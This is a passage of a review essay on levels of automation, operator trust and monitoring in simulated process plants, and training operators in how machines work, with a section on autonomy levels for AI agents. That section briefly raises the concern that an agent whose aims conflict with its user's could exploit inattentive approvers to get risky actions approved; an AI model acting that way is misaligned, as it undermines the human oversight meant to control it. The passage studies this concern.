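The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, came to a similar view in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It reviewed department-funded studies of levels of autonomy and concluded that they did little to help designers. The board thought the studies focused on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator, and wrongly implied that a vehicle would stay at one level for a whole mission.

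Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale forces a choice between human control and automation, when a good design can offer a lot of both. An email assistant could file hundreds of messages a day under rules the user wrote and can change, and let the user undo any of it with one click. It is hard to place that assistant on the ten-level scale.

Sheridan answered the complaint that the scale gives designers no guidance by saying that he and Verplank never intended it to. He also remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Sheridan (2011) later set out to distinguish the level of automation more sharply from supervisory control and from the authority to allocate tasks. Separating level from authority helps with the Patriot, because a crew can have full authority to switch to the semi-automatic mode and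 still leave the system in the automatic one.

Other researchers have kept the scale and added to it. *The 4D LINT Model of Function Allocation* calls the 1978 dimension useful but adds others for vehicles, including whether control is local or remote and how many agents share it. Endsley and Kaber, who had run the 1999 experiment together, both wrote for a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber opened the issue with a paper on the assumptions behind frameworks of types and levels of automation. Endsley answered that the level of automation is still a key part of designing autonomous systems.

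The critics are right that one number cannot describe a whole system, but the levels mark important differences in how a single decision is made, such as whether a missile needs an operator's approval or launches unless someone objects. Researchers also need a way to specify how much the computer did before they can say what happened when it failed. The scale is less useful than Johnson and colleagues' table for working out what the person needs to know at each level.

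### Levels for AI agents

Developers of AI agents face the same problem, because an agent can carry out a long series of steps with more or less involvement from its user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales that grade agents by their performance, by their own role, or by the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) use the user's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, and define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement.

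Their example is an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent's abilities and the request stay the same at all five levels.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps with searches, summaries and code | Control the whole workflow |
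| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but perhaps not take over |
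| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, and asks only for things such as a password or confirmation of the report's format | Approve or refuse, and specify beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the finished report without asking anything | Read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues keep an ordered scale, with the machine doing more at each higher level. Their approver has much the same job as the person at level 5 of the older scale. Part of the objection to a single scale therefore applies to theirs too, since a user could collaborate closely on the plan and then merely approve the code.

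Their biggest change is to grade a whole task, from planning to the finished report, whereas Sheridan and Verplank graded a single decision. They also define each level by what the user can do. Whether the user is told what the agent did no longer separates the upper levels, because even an observer can read a log. The user may also be another AI agent, which the 1978 scale did not cover.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They propose that an independent body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. A developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool, for example.

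Their proposed test for assigning a level separates autonomy from capability less clearly. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. An agent built to run without a user fits their definition of autonomy, but it would not qualify for level 5 if it usually failed. The same agent could also get a different level on easier tasks. The test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is useful but not quite what they set out to measure.

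Other frameworks have already adopted their levels or returned to the older ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, uses the five user roles and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels and relates them to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It separately considers who carries out a task, who breaks it into parts, who starts it and who may change the way people and AI work together.

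The user's role also affects what the user has to know. A collaborator who knows an agent's strengths and weaknesses can decide which parts of the work to give it. When the user is a consultant, the agent has to do more of the learning, finding out what the user knows and when to ask. An approver may have followed none of the work and still has to judge whether the next action is safe. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will accept requests without looking, and that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this to get risky actions approved. They leave open how to prevent this.

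## Trust and checking in simulated process plants

An operator who cannot watch everything a machine does has to decide when to check it. Sheridan and Hennessy treat this as a matter of trust, which they say has two dimensions. One is whether the operator can predict the consequences of an action, and the other is whether those consequences are desirable. A pump that always delivers a tenth too much is undesirable but predictable, so an operator can set it lower. A pump that is nearly always exact but occasionally stops without warning may perform better on average and still be harder to work with. Sheridan and Hennessy remark that operators who cannot avoid trouble would at least like to predict it.

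In practice, operators wonder whether to believe a warning light, whether an emergency system would work if needed, how much harder they can push the plant, and what will happen if they put off maintenance. Some of these questions are about what the machine does, and others about how accurately its instruments show its condition.

Operators' behavior depends on how trustworthy they think the machine is, even if they are wrong. Someone who distrusts a reliable controller will spend time checking its low-level functions. If the checking takes long enough, doing the job by hand is quicker than using the computer.

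Sheridan and Hennessy expected operators' trust to become more accurate with time if the operators got reasonable feedback. If feedback was lacking, they thought designers should make some aspects of the machine's performance easier to see. But they did not assume that seeing more of a machine's workings or performance would make people trust it more, and their evidence was mixed. They expected novices to distrust an unfamiliar system. Yet they cite a 1982 study by Wood in which some relatively inexperienced operators chose to use a computer algorithm for a task, even though readily available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster themselves.

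They also wanted a way to measure operators' trust, so that researchers could predict what operators would do. Much of the research that followed used a simulated dairy.

### A dairy on a screen

Neville Moray was one of the nine specialists at the 1983 workshop. He and Muir report two experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Jieun Lee later reprogrammed the plant and repeated the work in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020).

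In Jieun Lee's version, raw milk runs into a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. The valve sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, cooler milk back to the main vat, and hotter milk, which has burnt, to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. If that vat runs empty, the plant shuts down. The operator sets the heater by hand, but can either type in a flow rate for the pump or switch to an automatic controller, which matches the flow to the milk coming in.

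The experimenters could make the pump deliver a different rate from the one requested, and could also make its display misreport the rate. In Jieun Lee's version, the pump and the display could each be exact, 10% too high or randomly wrong, which gave nine combinations. After each run, participants rated the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line from "not at all" to "extremely high". The ratings covered their overall trust, their trust in the pump's response and in its display, and qualities such as its competence and predictability.

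Muir and Moray found that people based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence significantly reduced trust, even if it had no effect on how well the plant performed. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate automatic component in the same plant.

The spread of distrust within the pump may have been reasonable. Suppose an operator asks for a flow of 50 and the display reads 55. With faults the size Jieun Lee used, either the pump is delivering 55 and the display is right, or the pump is delivering 50 and the display reads 10% too high. The operator cannot tell which from the display, so it makes sense to doubt both functions until they find out. They could do so by watching how fast the main vat empties. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*,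 had already pointed out that the parts of a man-made system affect one another closely, so someone who knows about one part usually knows something about its neighbours.

Muir had adapted her account of trust in machines from psychologists' work on trust between people. She expected people to base their trust first on predictability (how consistently the machine acts), then on dependability (how far they can rely on the machine as a whole), and finally on faith that it will cope with situations it has not yet faced. Muir and Moray found the opposite order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at the start and predictability the best at the end. This may be because beginners have no record to go on, so they start from general expectations.

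Jieun Lee did not find either order. Twelve male students each needed between eight and seventeen training sessions, and the analysis covered the nine who kept the main vat from running empty. Dependability predicted their overall trust best at every stage. But nine people are too few to settle the matter, and the ratings of predictability and dependability were so closely related at two of the four stages that their effects were hard to separate. In *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2020) took the failure to replicate as a reason for further attempts.

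The faults also reduced trust less in the replication. Overall trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, while faults in the pump's response had no significant overall effect. In a later experiment with engineering students, dependability again predicted trust best at most stages, but faith was the best predictor when participants felt they understood the mechanism of every subsystem. That finding concerns what their trust was based on, not whether their faith in the plant was justified.

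### Trust and self-confidence

John Lee, who later wrote the review of trust with See, studied how trust changes over time and affects people's choices. In his doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), he reports four experiments with a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. He and Moray, who chaired his doctoral committee, published the work in papers in 1992 and 1994.

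Both brief and continuing faults affected trust over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's summary of the 1992 work, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even if the fault continued. The partial recovery makes sense if predictability matters as much as Sheridan and Hennessy thought, because people can learn to allow for a fault that stays the same. In several studies of automated driving that Lee reviews, however, trust recovered fully once the system had worked properly for a while.

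Trust alone did not explain when people used the automatic controllers. John Lee also asked them how confident they were in their ability to run the plant by hand. In outline, his model is

$$U_t = aU_{t-1} + b\,(T_t - C_t) + m$$

where $U_t$ is how much a person uses an automatic controller on trial $t$, $T_t$ is their trust in it, and $C_t$ is their confidence in controlling the plant manually. The constant $m$ stands for the person's general leaning towards or away from automation, and $a$ and $b$ are weights that John Lee estimated from the data.

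For example, suppose an operator rates their trust in the controller at 8 out of 10 and their own ability at 6. The difference of +2 favours automatic control. If a fault reduces their trust to 5, the difference becomes −1 and favours manual control. They may not switch immediately, because their use of automatic control on the previous trial also affects their choice. An operator who rated their own ability at 3 would still favour automatic control after the same fault.

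The model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. It also described people's behaviour under different faults in another experiment. The fit is good, but some of it comes from habit and personal leanings, so the percentages do not measure the effect of trust and self-confidence alone. The personal leanings corresponded to people's general attitudes towards automation.

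One finding is hard to explain by the difference between trust and self-confidence alone. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, introduced disturbances that made the plant harder to control by hand. This should have lowered people's self-confidence and led them to switch to automatic control. Very few switched, and the rest kept using manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. People did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. Those who stayed with manual control may have blamed the plant instead of themselves, or habit may have outweighed their drop in confidence.

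Muir and Moray also found a strong connection between trust and use. People used automation they trusted and did the job by hand when they distrusted it. In Jieun Lee's replication the correlation was only 0.31, partly because many participants never switched. Three always ran the pump by hand and three always left it to the automatic controller, however much they trusted the controller on a given run. *The dynamics of trust*, which compares automation with human partners in equivalent situations, also reports a connection between trust and handing over a task, though a weaker one for human partners.

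Trust affected both whether people used the automation and how closely they watched it. Muir and Moray found that people monitored automation more when they trusted it less, and so did John Lee. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that people checked the right amount.

A simulated dairy may also be a poor guide to how people behave when the stakes are real. Moray quotes the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's warning that laboratory tasks have clear goals and low stakes, whereas people in industry face risks that no laboratory can reproduce. The dairy experiments were better than most in that participants had hours of practice and had to live with the results of their own decisions, but no participant risked losing a job over a mistake.

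### What trust is based on

Trust helps people use machines they do not fully understand. Lee and See point out that it can also replace supervision where direct observation is impractical. The dairy operators who watched a trusted controller less were using trust in this way. Whether this is safe depends on what they base their trust on and how well it matches what the machine can do.

Lee and See's three bases of trust, performance, process and purpose, give the operator of the milk pump different reasons to trust its controller. The operator can judge performance by comparing the flow requested with the flow delivered over many runs. To judge process, the operator asks whether the controller's method suits the situation. Setting the pump's flow by measuring the incoming milk is suitable if the incoming flow is steady, but perhaps not if it surges. An operator who relies on purpose may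 trust a controller on its first day, believing that its makers designed it for this plant. That trust would be misplaced if they had designed it for a smaller one.

These bases can support one another or conflict. An operator might know that a controller's method is crude but trust it because it has worked for a year. Operators may need only a rough idea of the method for trust based on process, and none for trust based on performance if they have a record of how the controller has performed.

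Besides calibration, Lee and See use resolution and specificity to measure how well trust fits a machine. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Suppose one controller gets 95% of batches right and another gets 60%, but an operator rates their trust in the first at 80 out of 100 and in the second at 75. This operator slightly underrates the good controller and overrates the poor one, and hardly distinguishes between them.

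Trust is specific when it attaches to the right part of the machine at the right time. An operator with high functional specificity may trust the pump's response but not its display. Muir and Moray's participants showed this only in part, because their distrust of one function spread to the same component's other functions, though not to other components. With high temporal specificity, trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the machine's capability. John Lee found that faults affected trust over several trials, which suggests that people adjust their trust more slowly. This can be reasonable, since one normal run after a failure does not show that the machine is working properly again.

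Sheridan listed seven attributes that make a machine trustworthy. He first proposed them for military command and control and returned to them in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (Sheridan, 2019). The table applies them to the automatic controller of the milk pump.

| Attribute | Meaning | Example from the dairy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical reliability | It makes few errors | How often it sets the wrong flow |
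| Usefulness | It does what matters most | Whether it helps produce more pasteurised milk |
| Robustness | It can handle variations of the task | Whether it copes when the supply of raw milk drops |
| Understandability | It reveals how and why it acts | Whether it shows the rule it uses to set the flow |
| Explication of intent | It tells the user what it will do next | Whether it announces a change of flow beforehand |
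| Familiarity | The user has experience with it | How many runs the operator has done with it |
| Dependence | The user relies on it compared with other ways of doing the task | Whether the operator could run the pump by hand instead |

The first five attributes belong to the automation and the last two to the user. Only understandability requires the machine to show its workings. Sheridan considers it similar to Muir and Moray's predictability, because users who understand how automation works can predict what it will do. But an operator can also predict what a pump will do from a hundred previous runs, without understanding how it works, so the two are less similar than he suggests. The difference matters for neural networks, whose decisions Sheridan thinks people essentially cannot understand. These networks can still be reliable and familiar, and an operator may be able to predict what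 they will do in conditions similar to past ones.

Sheridan adds six attributes for more intelligent automation, adapted from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on human morality: care, liberty, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Fairness in his scheme means partly that automation should not demand more skill than its user can be expected to have, and should indicate when it cannot do what the user asks. He acknowledges that he has no data to support the scheme, and he thinks the importance of each attribute depends entirely on context. Reliability matters so much in a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown system that the other attributes are essentially irrelevant, whereas a buyer may return a working coffee maker because it is ugly.

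### How often to look

Moray described normal supervision as essentially a search task. The operator knows what value each variable should have and how far it may stray, and scans the displays to check that each one is within bounds. Looking takes time and attention, and sometimes an action such as calling up a reading on a screen. The operator therefore needs some way to decide how often to look.

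In 1970, Sheridan worked out a procedure for deciding how often a supervisor should check a process. The supervisor takes a reading, resets the controls using the best information available, and waits before taking another. Checking too often wastes effort, but if the supervisor waits too long, the process changes and the setting no longer suits it. Before taking a reading, the supervisor considers the possible results, how likely each is, and how much each would improve the next setting. The average improvement, weighted by likelihood, is the reading's value. The supervisor then chooses the waiting time that gives the best overall result after accounting for the effort of taking readings. Statisticians call this preposterior analysis because it estimates the value of information before anyone has it.

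A simplified version, made up here for illustration, shows the trade-off. Suppose each look costs $c$, and the loss per minute from an outdated setting starts at zero and grows by $k$ for every minute since the last look. If the operator looks every $T$ minutes, the average cost per minute is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{kT}{2}$$

The first part is the cost of looking, and the second is the loss from outdated settings. The total is lowest when

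$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{k}}$$

If a look costs 2 and the loss per minute grows by 1 each minute after a look, the operator should look every two minutes, at a total cost of 2 per minute. Looking every minute or every four minutes would cost 2.5 per minute. If the process became four times as volatile, so that $k$ rose to 4, the operator should look twice as often. To choose the interval, the operator needs to know how quickly the process goes wrong but doesn't need to understand the cause.

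Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, asked people to predict a randomly varying signal. Taking samples and making larger errors both worsened their result. People tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when a long interval would have been best.

Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what kind of signal would have made each person's behaviour closest to ideal. In the simplified version above, someone who looks twice as often as they should is behaving correctly for a process four times as volatile. They may be deciding sensibly based on a mistaken belief about the process. Sheridan and Hennessy later described the same problem in operators who spend time checking a machine that deserves their trust.

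### When a check is worth its cost

A similar calculation can tell an operator whether to check a single piece of work. Let $p$ be the probability that the work contains an error, $d$ the probability that a check would detect it, and $L$ the loss that detecting it would prevent. If a check costs $c$, it is worth making when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

The calculation reflects both dimensions of trust that Sheridan and Hennessy identified, because $p$ is a prediction of what will happen and $L$ measures how undesirable that outcome would be.

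Suppose, for illustration, that a bad batch of milk costs a dairy £100 if it leaves the plant, and that a £3 test catches 80% of bad batches. If 5% of batches are bad, a test prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × £100 = £4, which is more than it costs, so the operator should test. If only 3% are bad, a test prevents an average loss of £2.40, so the operator should release the batch untested.

Testing a hundred batches costs £300. At a 5% error rate, five are bad and the tests catch four, which saves £400. At 3%, the tests save an average of £240. Testing breaks even at an error rate of 3.75%.

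The operator can do this calculation without knowing how the plant works. If two plants have different mechanisms but the same error rate and costs, the operator should make the same decision for both. An operator who understands every valve but does not know how often batches go wrong does not have enough information to decide.

The calculation also shows how trust can mislead people. Muir and Moray's participants lost trust after errors that did not affect the plant's performance. If such an error is harmless, $L$ is zero and the error is not worth checking for. It may still be evidence that more serious errors are likely, in which case the operator should raise their estimate of $p$ for those, but the harmless error itself is not a reason to check everything.

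### Where the error rate comes from

The operator can get the error rate from records of earlier batches, tests on batches of known quality, or another plant that uses the same equipment for the same work. The equipment's makers may also have test results. The rate is useful only if the earlier work resembles the work the operator now has to judge.

An operator who relies on an average can miss large differences between batches. Suppose that 3% of all batches are bad, but the rate is 1% for the four-fifths made from fresh milk and 11% for the fifth made from milk that has stood overnight. Going by the average, the operator would test nothing. But testing an overnight batch prevents an average loss of £8.80, while testing a fresh one prevents only 80p, so the operator should test all the overnight batches and none of the fresh ones. This is an example of functional specificity, which requires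 the operator to know the plant's behaviour in more detail but not to understand its mechanism.

A short record can be misleading too. If 14% of batches were bad, an operator would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 20 good ones in a row, so a run of that length doesn't show that the plant rarely fails. To rule out an error rate above the break-even point of 3.75% with the same confidence, the operator would need about 80 good batches and no bad ones. This assumes that batches fail independently. If a broken thermometer spoils every batch until someone replaces it, errors come in runs, and an operator who finds one bad batch should test the next, however good the long-term record is.

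Records also leave out the bad batches that the tests fail to catch. If 4.5% of batches are bad and the tests catch 80% of those, the records will show 3.6%. Someone who takes 3.6% as the true error rate will calculate that a test prevents an average loss of £2.88, and will stop testing. A test actually prevents an average loss of £3.60, so testing is still worthwhile.

An operator who stops testing also stops collecting records, and may not learn that the plant has got worse until customers complain. People who trust automation monitor it less, so they can lose the feedback that would show when their trust is no longer justified. Testing a few batches at random is therefore worthwhile even when the error rate is below the break-even point. These tests cost more than they save on the batches tested, but they show whether the error rate has changed.

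The record is least useful when conditions are new. If the dairy switches to goat's milk or gets new control software, the old error rate may no longer apply. The operator can test everything at first to build a new record, which is reasonable when a bad batch costs £100. Someone who knows the mechanism might predict which changes matter, or suggest a cheaper test that catches more errors. That knowledge would improve the numbers that go into the calculation.

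When the possible loss is very large, trial and error may not be an option. Suppose that a check still costs £3 and catches 80% of errors, but an error costs £1 million. The check is then worth making unless the error rate is below 3.75 in a million. Establishing such a low rate from experience alone would take about 800,000 cases without an error. No reactor's emergency shutdown system will ever have a record like that, because reactors rarely use it. Engineers have to estimate its reliability by testing its parts and working out how they could fail together. Operators who don't understand the mechanism can use that estimate only because the engineers understand it.

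## Experiments that taught operators how the machine works

The dairy operator could use the error rate alone to decide when to test a batch, but might run the plant better after learning how it works inside. In the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists tested whether this kind of knowledge helps by teaching some people how a machine worked and others only how to operate it.

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, describe two strong and opposite intuitions, one that knowing how a device works must greatly help people learn to use it, and the other that it hardly matters. Almost anyone could dial an overseas call, though very few callers knew how the telephone system connected it. Some large makers of word processors had apparently decided not to explain how the machine worked in their instructions. Many customers still learned to use the machines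 in a reasonable time, although many of their mistakes seemed to come from not knowing how the machines worked.

### A calculator and a control panel

In *Mental Models and Problem Solving in Using a Calculator* (1983), Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran taught beginners to use a calculator that stores numbers in a stack. To add two and three, the user types 2, ENTER, 3 and then the plus key. Everyone learned step-by-step methods for typical problems, and one group also learned about the stack. That group did about as well as the others on routine problems but better on problems that required a new method.

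For example, to divide 10 by the sum of 2 and 3, someone who knows only the recipe can add 2 and 3, write down the answer, and start again with 10. With knowledge of the stack, a person can type 10 first, leave it on the stack while adding the other two numbers, and then press the divide key.

Kieras and Bovair used a control panel with a power switch, a three-way selector, two buttons and four lights. The operator's goal was to make one of the lights flash. They recruited 40 people on a university campus and taught them ten procedures, two for when the device was working and eight for when part of it had failed. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram and a description of what was supposedly inside, and had to pass a quiz on them.

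The description came from the television series *Star Trek*, and the panel supposedly fired a starship's phasers, or energy weapons. Power flowed from the ship to a booster, which fed two energy stores, the main and secondary accumulators. The selector connected one accumulator to the phasers, and each accumulator had its own firing button. Three of the lights showed whether ship's power was on, whether the booster was working and whether the main accumulator was working. The fourth flashed when the phasers fired. The secondary accumulator had no light. The lesson did not explain how a booster or an accumulator works.

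Both groups then received the same training in the procedures. They took two tests immediately afterwards and a third about a week later, all without the diagram.

| Measure | Learned by rote | Learned the mechanism first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Average errors per procedure in the teaching phase | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Correct responses over all three tests | 67% | 80% |
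| Correct responses after a week | 71% | 79% |
| Shortcuts after a week, where one was possible | 16% | 48% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 20.1 seconds | 16.8 seconds |

The shortcuts are the most interesting result. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made four procedures inefficient. If the booster light stayed off, for example, the phasers could not fire, but the procedure still required people to set the selector and press a button before reporting the fault. Someone who knew what the light meant could report the fault immediately.

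The advantage in learning time came mostly from three procedures, the first one and the two that introduced a failed accumulator. People who had learned the mechanism mastered one of the accumulator procedures in 137 seconds, compared with 380 for the rote group. The groups did not differ reliably on the other seven procedures.

The lesson on the mechanism took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds of training on the ten procedures, so the people who received it spent about six minutes longer learning. At that rate, the lesson would have saved as much time as it took if there had been about 15 procedures. It was still worthwhile for anyone who valued the better results a week later.

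Knowing the mechanism did not prevent the most common error. If the main accumulator's light was on but the phasers did not fire, the phasers had to be broken, and trying the other accumulator was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway, apparently because they had merged several procedures into one habit of always trying the other accumulator. They had practised the correct procedure, and the diagram contained everything needed to see that this was wrong.

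People who knew the mechanism made one kind of error more often than the rote group. They sometimes concluded that the device could not work, presumably by misinterpreting the lights, and reported a fault without pressing the firing button. This accounted for 28% of their 174 errors, compared with 5% of the rote group's 300. Kieras and Bovair took this as evidence that a model of a device can impair some parts of performance.

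### Working out a procedure without instructions

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the lesson helped because people could use it to work out the steps. They tested this with ten students, who had to discover the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Five had studied the mechanism and could see the diagram throughout.

The five students with the diagram found the procedure for the main accumulator in an average of 7.4 actions; the minimum was seven. They then found the procedure for the secondary accumulator in five actions, the minimum. Of the five students without the diagram, four found the secondary accumulator's procedure first, after an average of 26 actions.

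The students then worked through the faults. On the first run, those with the diagram tried an average of 9.2 actions per fault, and those without it tried 23.1. By the third run, the students without the diagram had learned by trial and error what the others had worked out from it. They needed only 8.2 actions, about as few as the others had needed on their second run.

The diagram would have ruled out many of their errors. On the first run, more than half of their button presses made no sense given how the mechanism worked, such as pressing the main firing button with the selector on the secondary accumulator. One student with the diagram also pressed the firing button with the power off, which looked pointless, but he explained that he wanted to see whether the accumulators still held a charge.

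Students without the diagram also found the device much more frustrating. They said it seemed random, and some suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. The device behaved the same way for everyone, but only the students with the diagram had a coherent explanation for what it did.

The lesson had included an entertaining story, a reason for each component, and an account of which control affected which path, any of which might have helped. To separate their effects, Kieras divided 30 students into four groups in a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (1984). One group received essentially the original lesson. A second saw the same connections without the story, and the phasers were renamed a "pulser". A third read about the physics of phasers, including matter, antimatter and rings of stored energy, but nothing about the controls. The fourth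 received no lesson.

Both groups that knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions per situation. The group that had studied the physics needed 17.7, and the group without a lesson needed 24.3. The difference between these last two could easily have been due to chance. The story had no reliable effect. The physics lesson was about as long as the others and also ended with a quiz, so extra study or greater interest in the device cannot explain why knowing the connections helped.

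Kieras also wrote a computer program that worked out the procedures from the connections and a few general rules about the flow of power. The program needed more reasoning before some actions than others, and people paused longer before those same actions. A very shallow account of the mechanism was therefore enough to work out what to do. It named the parts and showed which control or light belonged to which path, but did not explain how each part worked inside.

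### Theory and rules in simulated plants

A chemical plant operator may have to diagnose a fault from dozens of instruments. Duncan and Shepherd developed a simulator for practising this, described in *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975). They found it harder to realistically simulate what the operator sees than what the operator does in response.

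Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan compared three ways of training people to diagnose such faults in *Diagnosis of Plant Failures from a Control Panel* (1977). One group learned some theory of how the plant worked, another learned diagnostic rules, and the third received neither. All three groups then practised identifying faults from the panel. They did about equally well on the faults they had practised. On new faults, the group taught rules did best, and the group taught only theory did no better than the group taught neither.

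This result seems to contradict the control-panel experiments, in which knowing the mechanism helped people deal with faults they had not seen before. But a diagnostic rule can contain a good deal of knowledge about a plant's structure. For example, one rule might be that a high level in a tank and a low flow out of it point to a failed pump or a valve stuck shut. Someone using this rule knows which pump and valve affect the tank, and knowing connections of this kind helped Kieras's students. A lesson on the chemistry of the process could leave these connections out, as the lesson on phaser physics did.

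Nancy Morris directly compared theory and procedures using PLANT, a simulated plant in which fluid flows through tanks connected by valves. Operators had to keep production going while they diagnosed familiar and unfamiliar faults. *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (Morris, 1983) and *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985) both report this comparison.

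All four groups received basic instructions. The first also learned principles, meaning how changes in one part of the plant affected others over time. The second learned procedures, or guidelines for running the plant. The third learned both, and how the procedures followed from the principles. The fourth received no further instruction. For example, a principle might be that fluid flows faster between two tanks when their levels differ more, and a procedure might be to keep the levels similar.

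A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, but they did not differ in how much they produced or in how well they diagnosed unfamiliar faults. The people who had learned procedures ran the plant more steadily. Learning the principles had no apparent effect on performance.

The written test showed that people had learned the principles, but they either could not use them or did not need to. An operator who knows a principle about flow still has to work out which valve to turn while the plant keeps running. The simulation may also have shown everyone how the tanks and valves were connected, in which case all four groups already had the most useful knowledge of the mechanism. Morris recommended that trainers be selective about teaching theory and that designers help operators use the knowledge they already have.

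### When knowing the mechanism helps

Kieras and Bovair's explanation fits most of these results. They argue that knowledge of the mechanism helps only when a person has to infer what to do and the knowledge makes that inference possible.

Routine operation does not meet the first condition, because a person who has practised a procedure remembers the next step and doesn't need to work it out. That is why the stack made little difference to ordinary sums. After a week, when nothing was wrong and the main accumulator was in use, 95% of the rote group's responses were still correct, compared with 99% for the people who had learned the mechanism.

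An operator facing a new fault has to infer the procedure, but may not know anything that helps. Kieras and Bovair's students who knew only the physics of phasers had this problem. Students who had the connections in front of them could trace the path from the power supply to the phasers and see where it was broken. The principles taught in PLANT may also have given operators nothing useful to infer a procedure from.

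Both conditions can hold even when the machine is working properly. An operator may want to do something that no procedure covers, find a quicker method, or reconstruct a step forgotten after a long break. An operator who knows the mechanism has a second way to recover the forgotten step.

Experts usually know both how a machine works and how to operate it, so their skill can seem to depend more on knowing the mechanism than it does. Kieras and Bovair suggest that an expert may rely on well-practised procedures even for many faults, and think about the mechanism only in special circumstances.

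### Learning why an aid makes mistakes

With automation, the operator also has to decide whether to rely on it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer.

The students at first thought the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might make them. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

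The change was therefore warranted only for a good aid. Suppose a student working alone is right on 80% of the slides. The student should generally accept the answers of an aid that is right 90% of the time, but not those of one that is right 70% of the time. An explanation such as "it can mistake a bush for a person" would be true of both aids. It gives a reason for the mistakes but not their frequency, so the student cannot use it to decide which aid to believe.

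The explanation could also improve the student's decisions by showing which answers to doubt. A student who knew that bushes caused false alarms could check the slides with bushes and accept the aid's other answers. Lee and See recommend this specific kind of trust. Dzindolet and colleagues instead found that trust and reliance rose even where they should not have.

One possible reason is that knowing why an aid makes mistakes lets people see them as understandable exceptions rather than signs that it is broken. Similarly, students who knew how the control panel worked were less inclined to call it random, but they could also test their understanding by pressing a button and seeing whether the phasers fired. An explanation of an aid's mistakes reassures people without any such test. The experimenters supplied the explanation here, but one produced by an AI system could raise trust in the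 same way.

### The case for teaching the mechanism anyway

Nobody can write a procedure for every combination of faults. The imaginary phaser system had four components, each of which could be working or broken, which gives 16 combinations. Kieras and Bovair's ten procedures covered only seven of them. A plant with 20 such components would have more than a million combinations. An operator who knows how the parts are connected can try to reason about a combination that the designers never considered, whereas one who knows only procedures has to use the closest one, which may not work.

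Accidents support this argument. Embrey (2009), in *A Human Factors Approach to Managing Competency in Handling Process Control Disturbances*, observes that training for process plants often doesn't systematically teach the skills staff need to handle disturbances. Investigations have linked such failures to the accidents at Longford, an Australian gas plant, and at Milford Haven, a Welsh oil refinery. Routine performance would not reveal the gap, because normal operation doesn't require the missing knowledge.

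The experiments support part of this argument. People who knew the connections in the control panel dealt with unfamiliar faults far more efficiently. But learning principles did not help people diagnose unfamiliar faults in PLANT, and theory alone did not help Shepherd and his colleagues' trainees with new faults. The possibility that an operator will have to reason about a new fault therefore does not justify every lesson on how a plant works. The lesson has to connect what the operator can see and do with the parts that may have failed.

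The number of combinations also exaggerates how much the operator has to know, since many faults call for the same response. Three rules are enough for all 16 combinations in the phaser system, assuming that the lights are accurate:

1. If the booster light is off, report a fault.
2. If the main accumulator's light is on, use that accumulator, and report a fault if the phasers don't fire.
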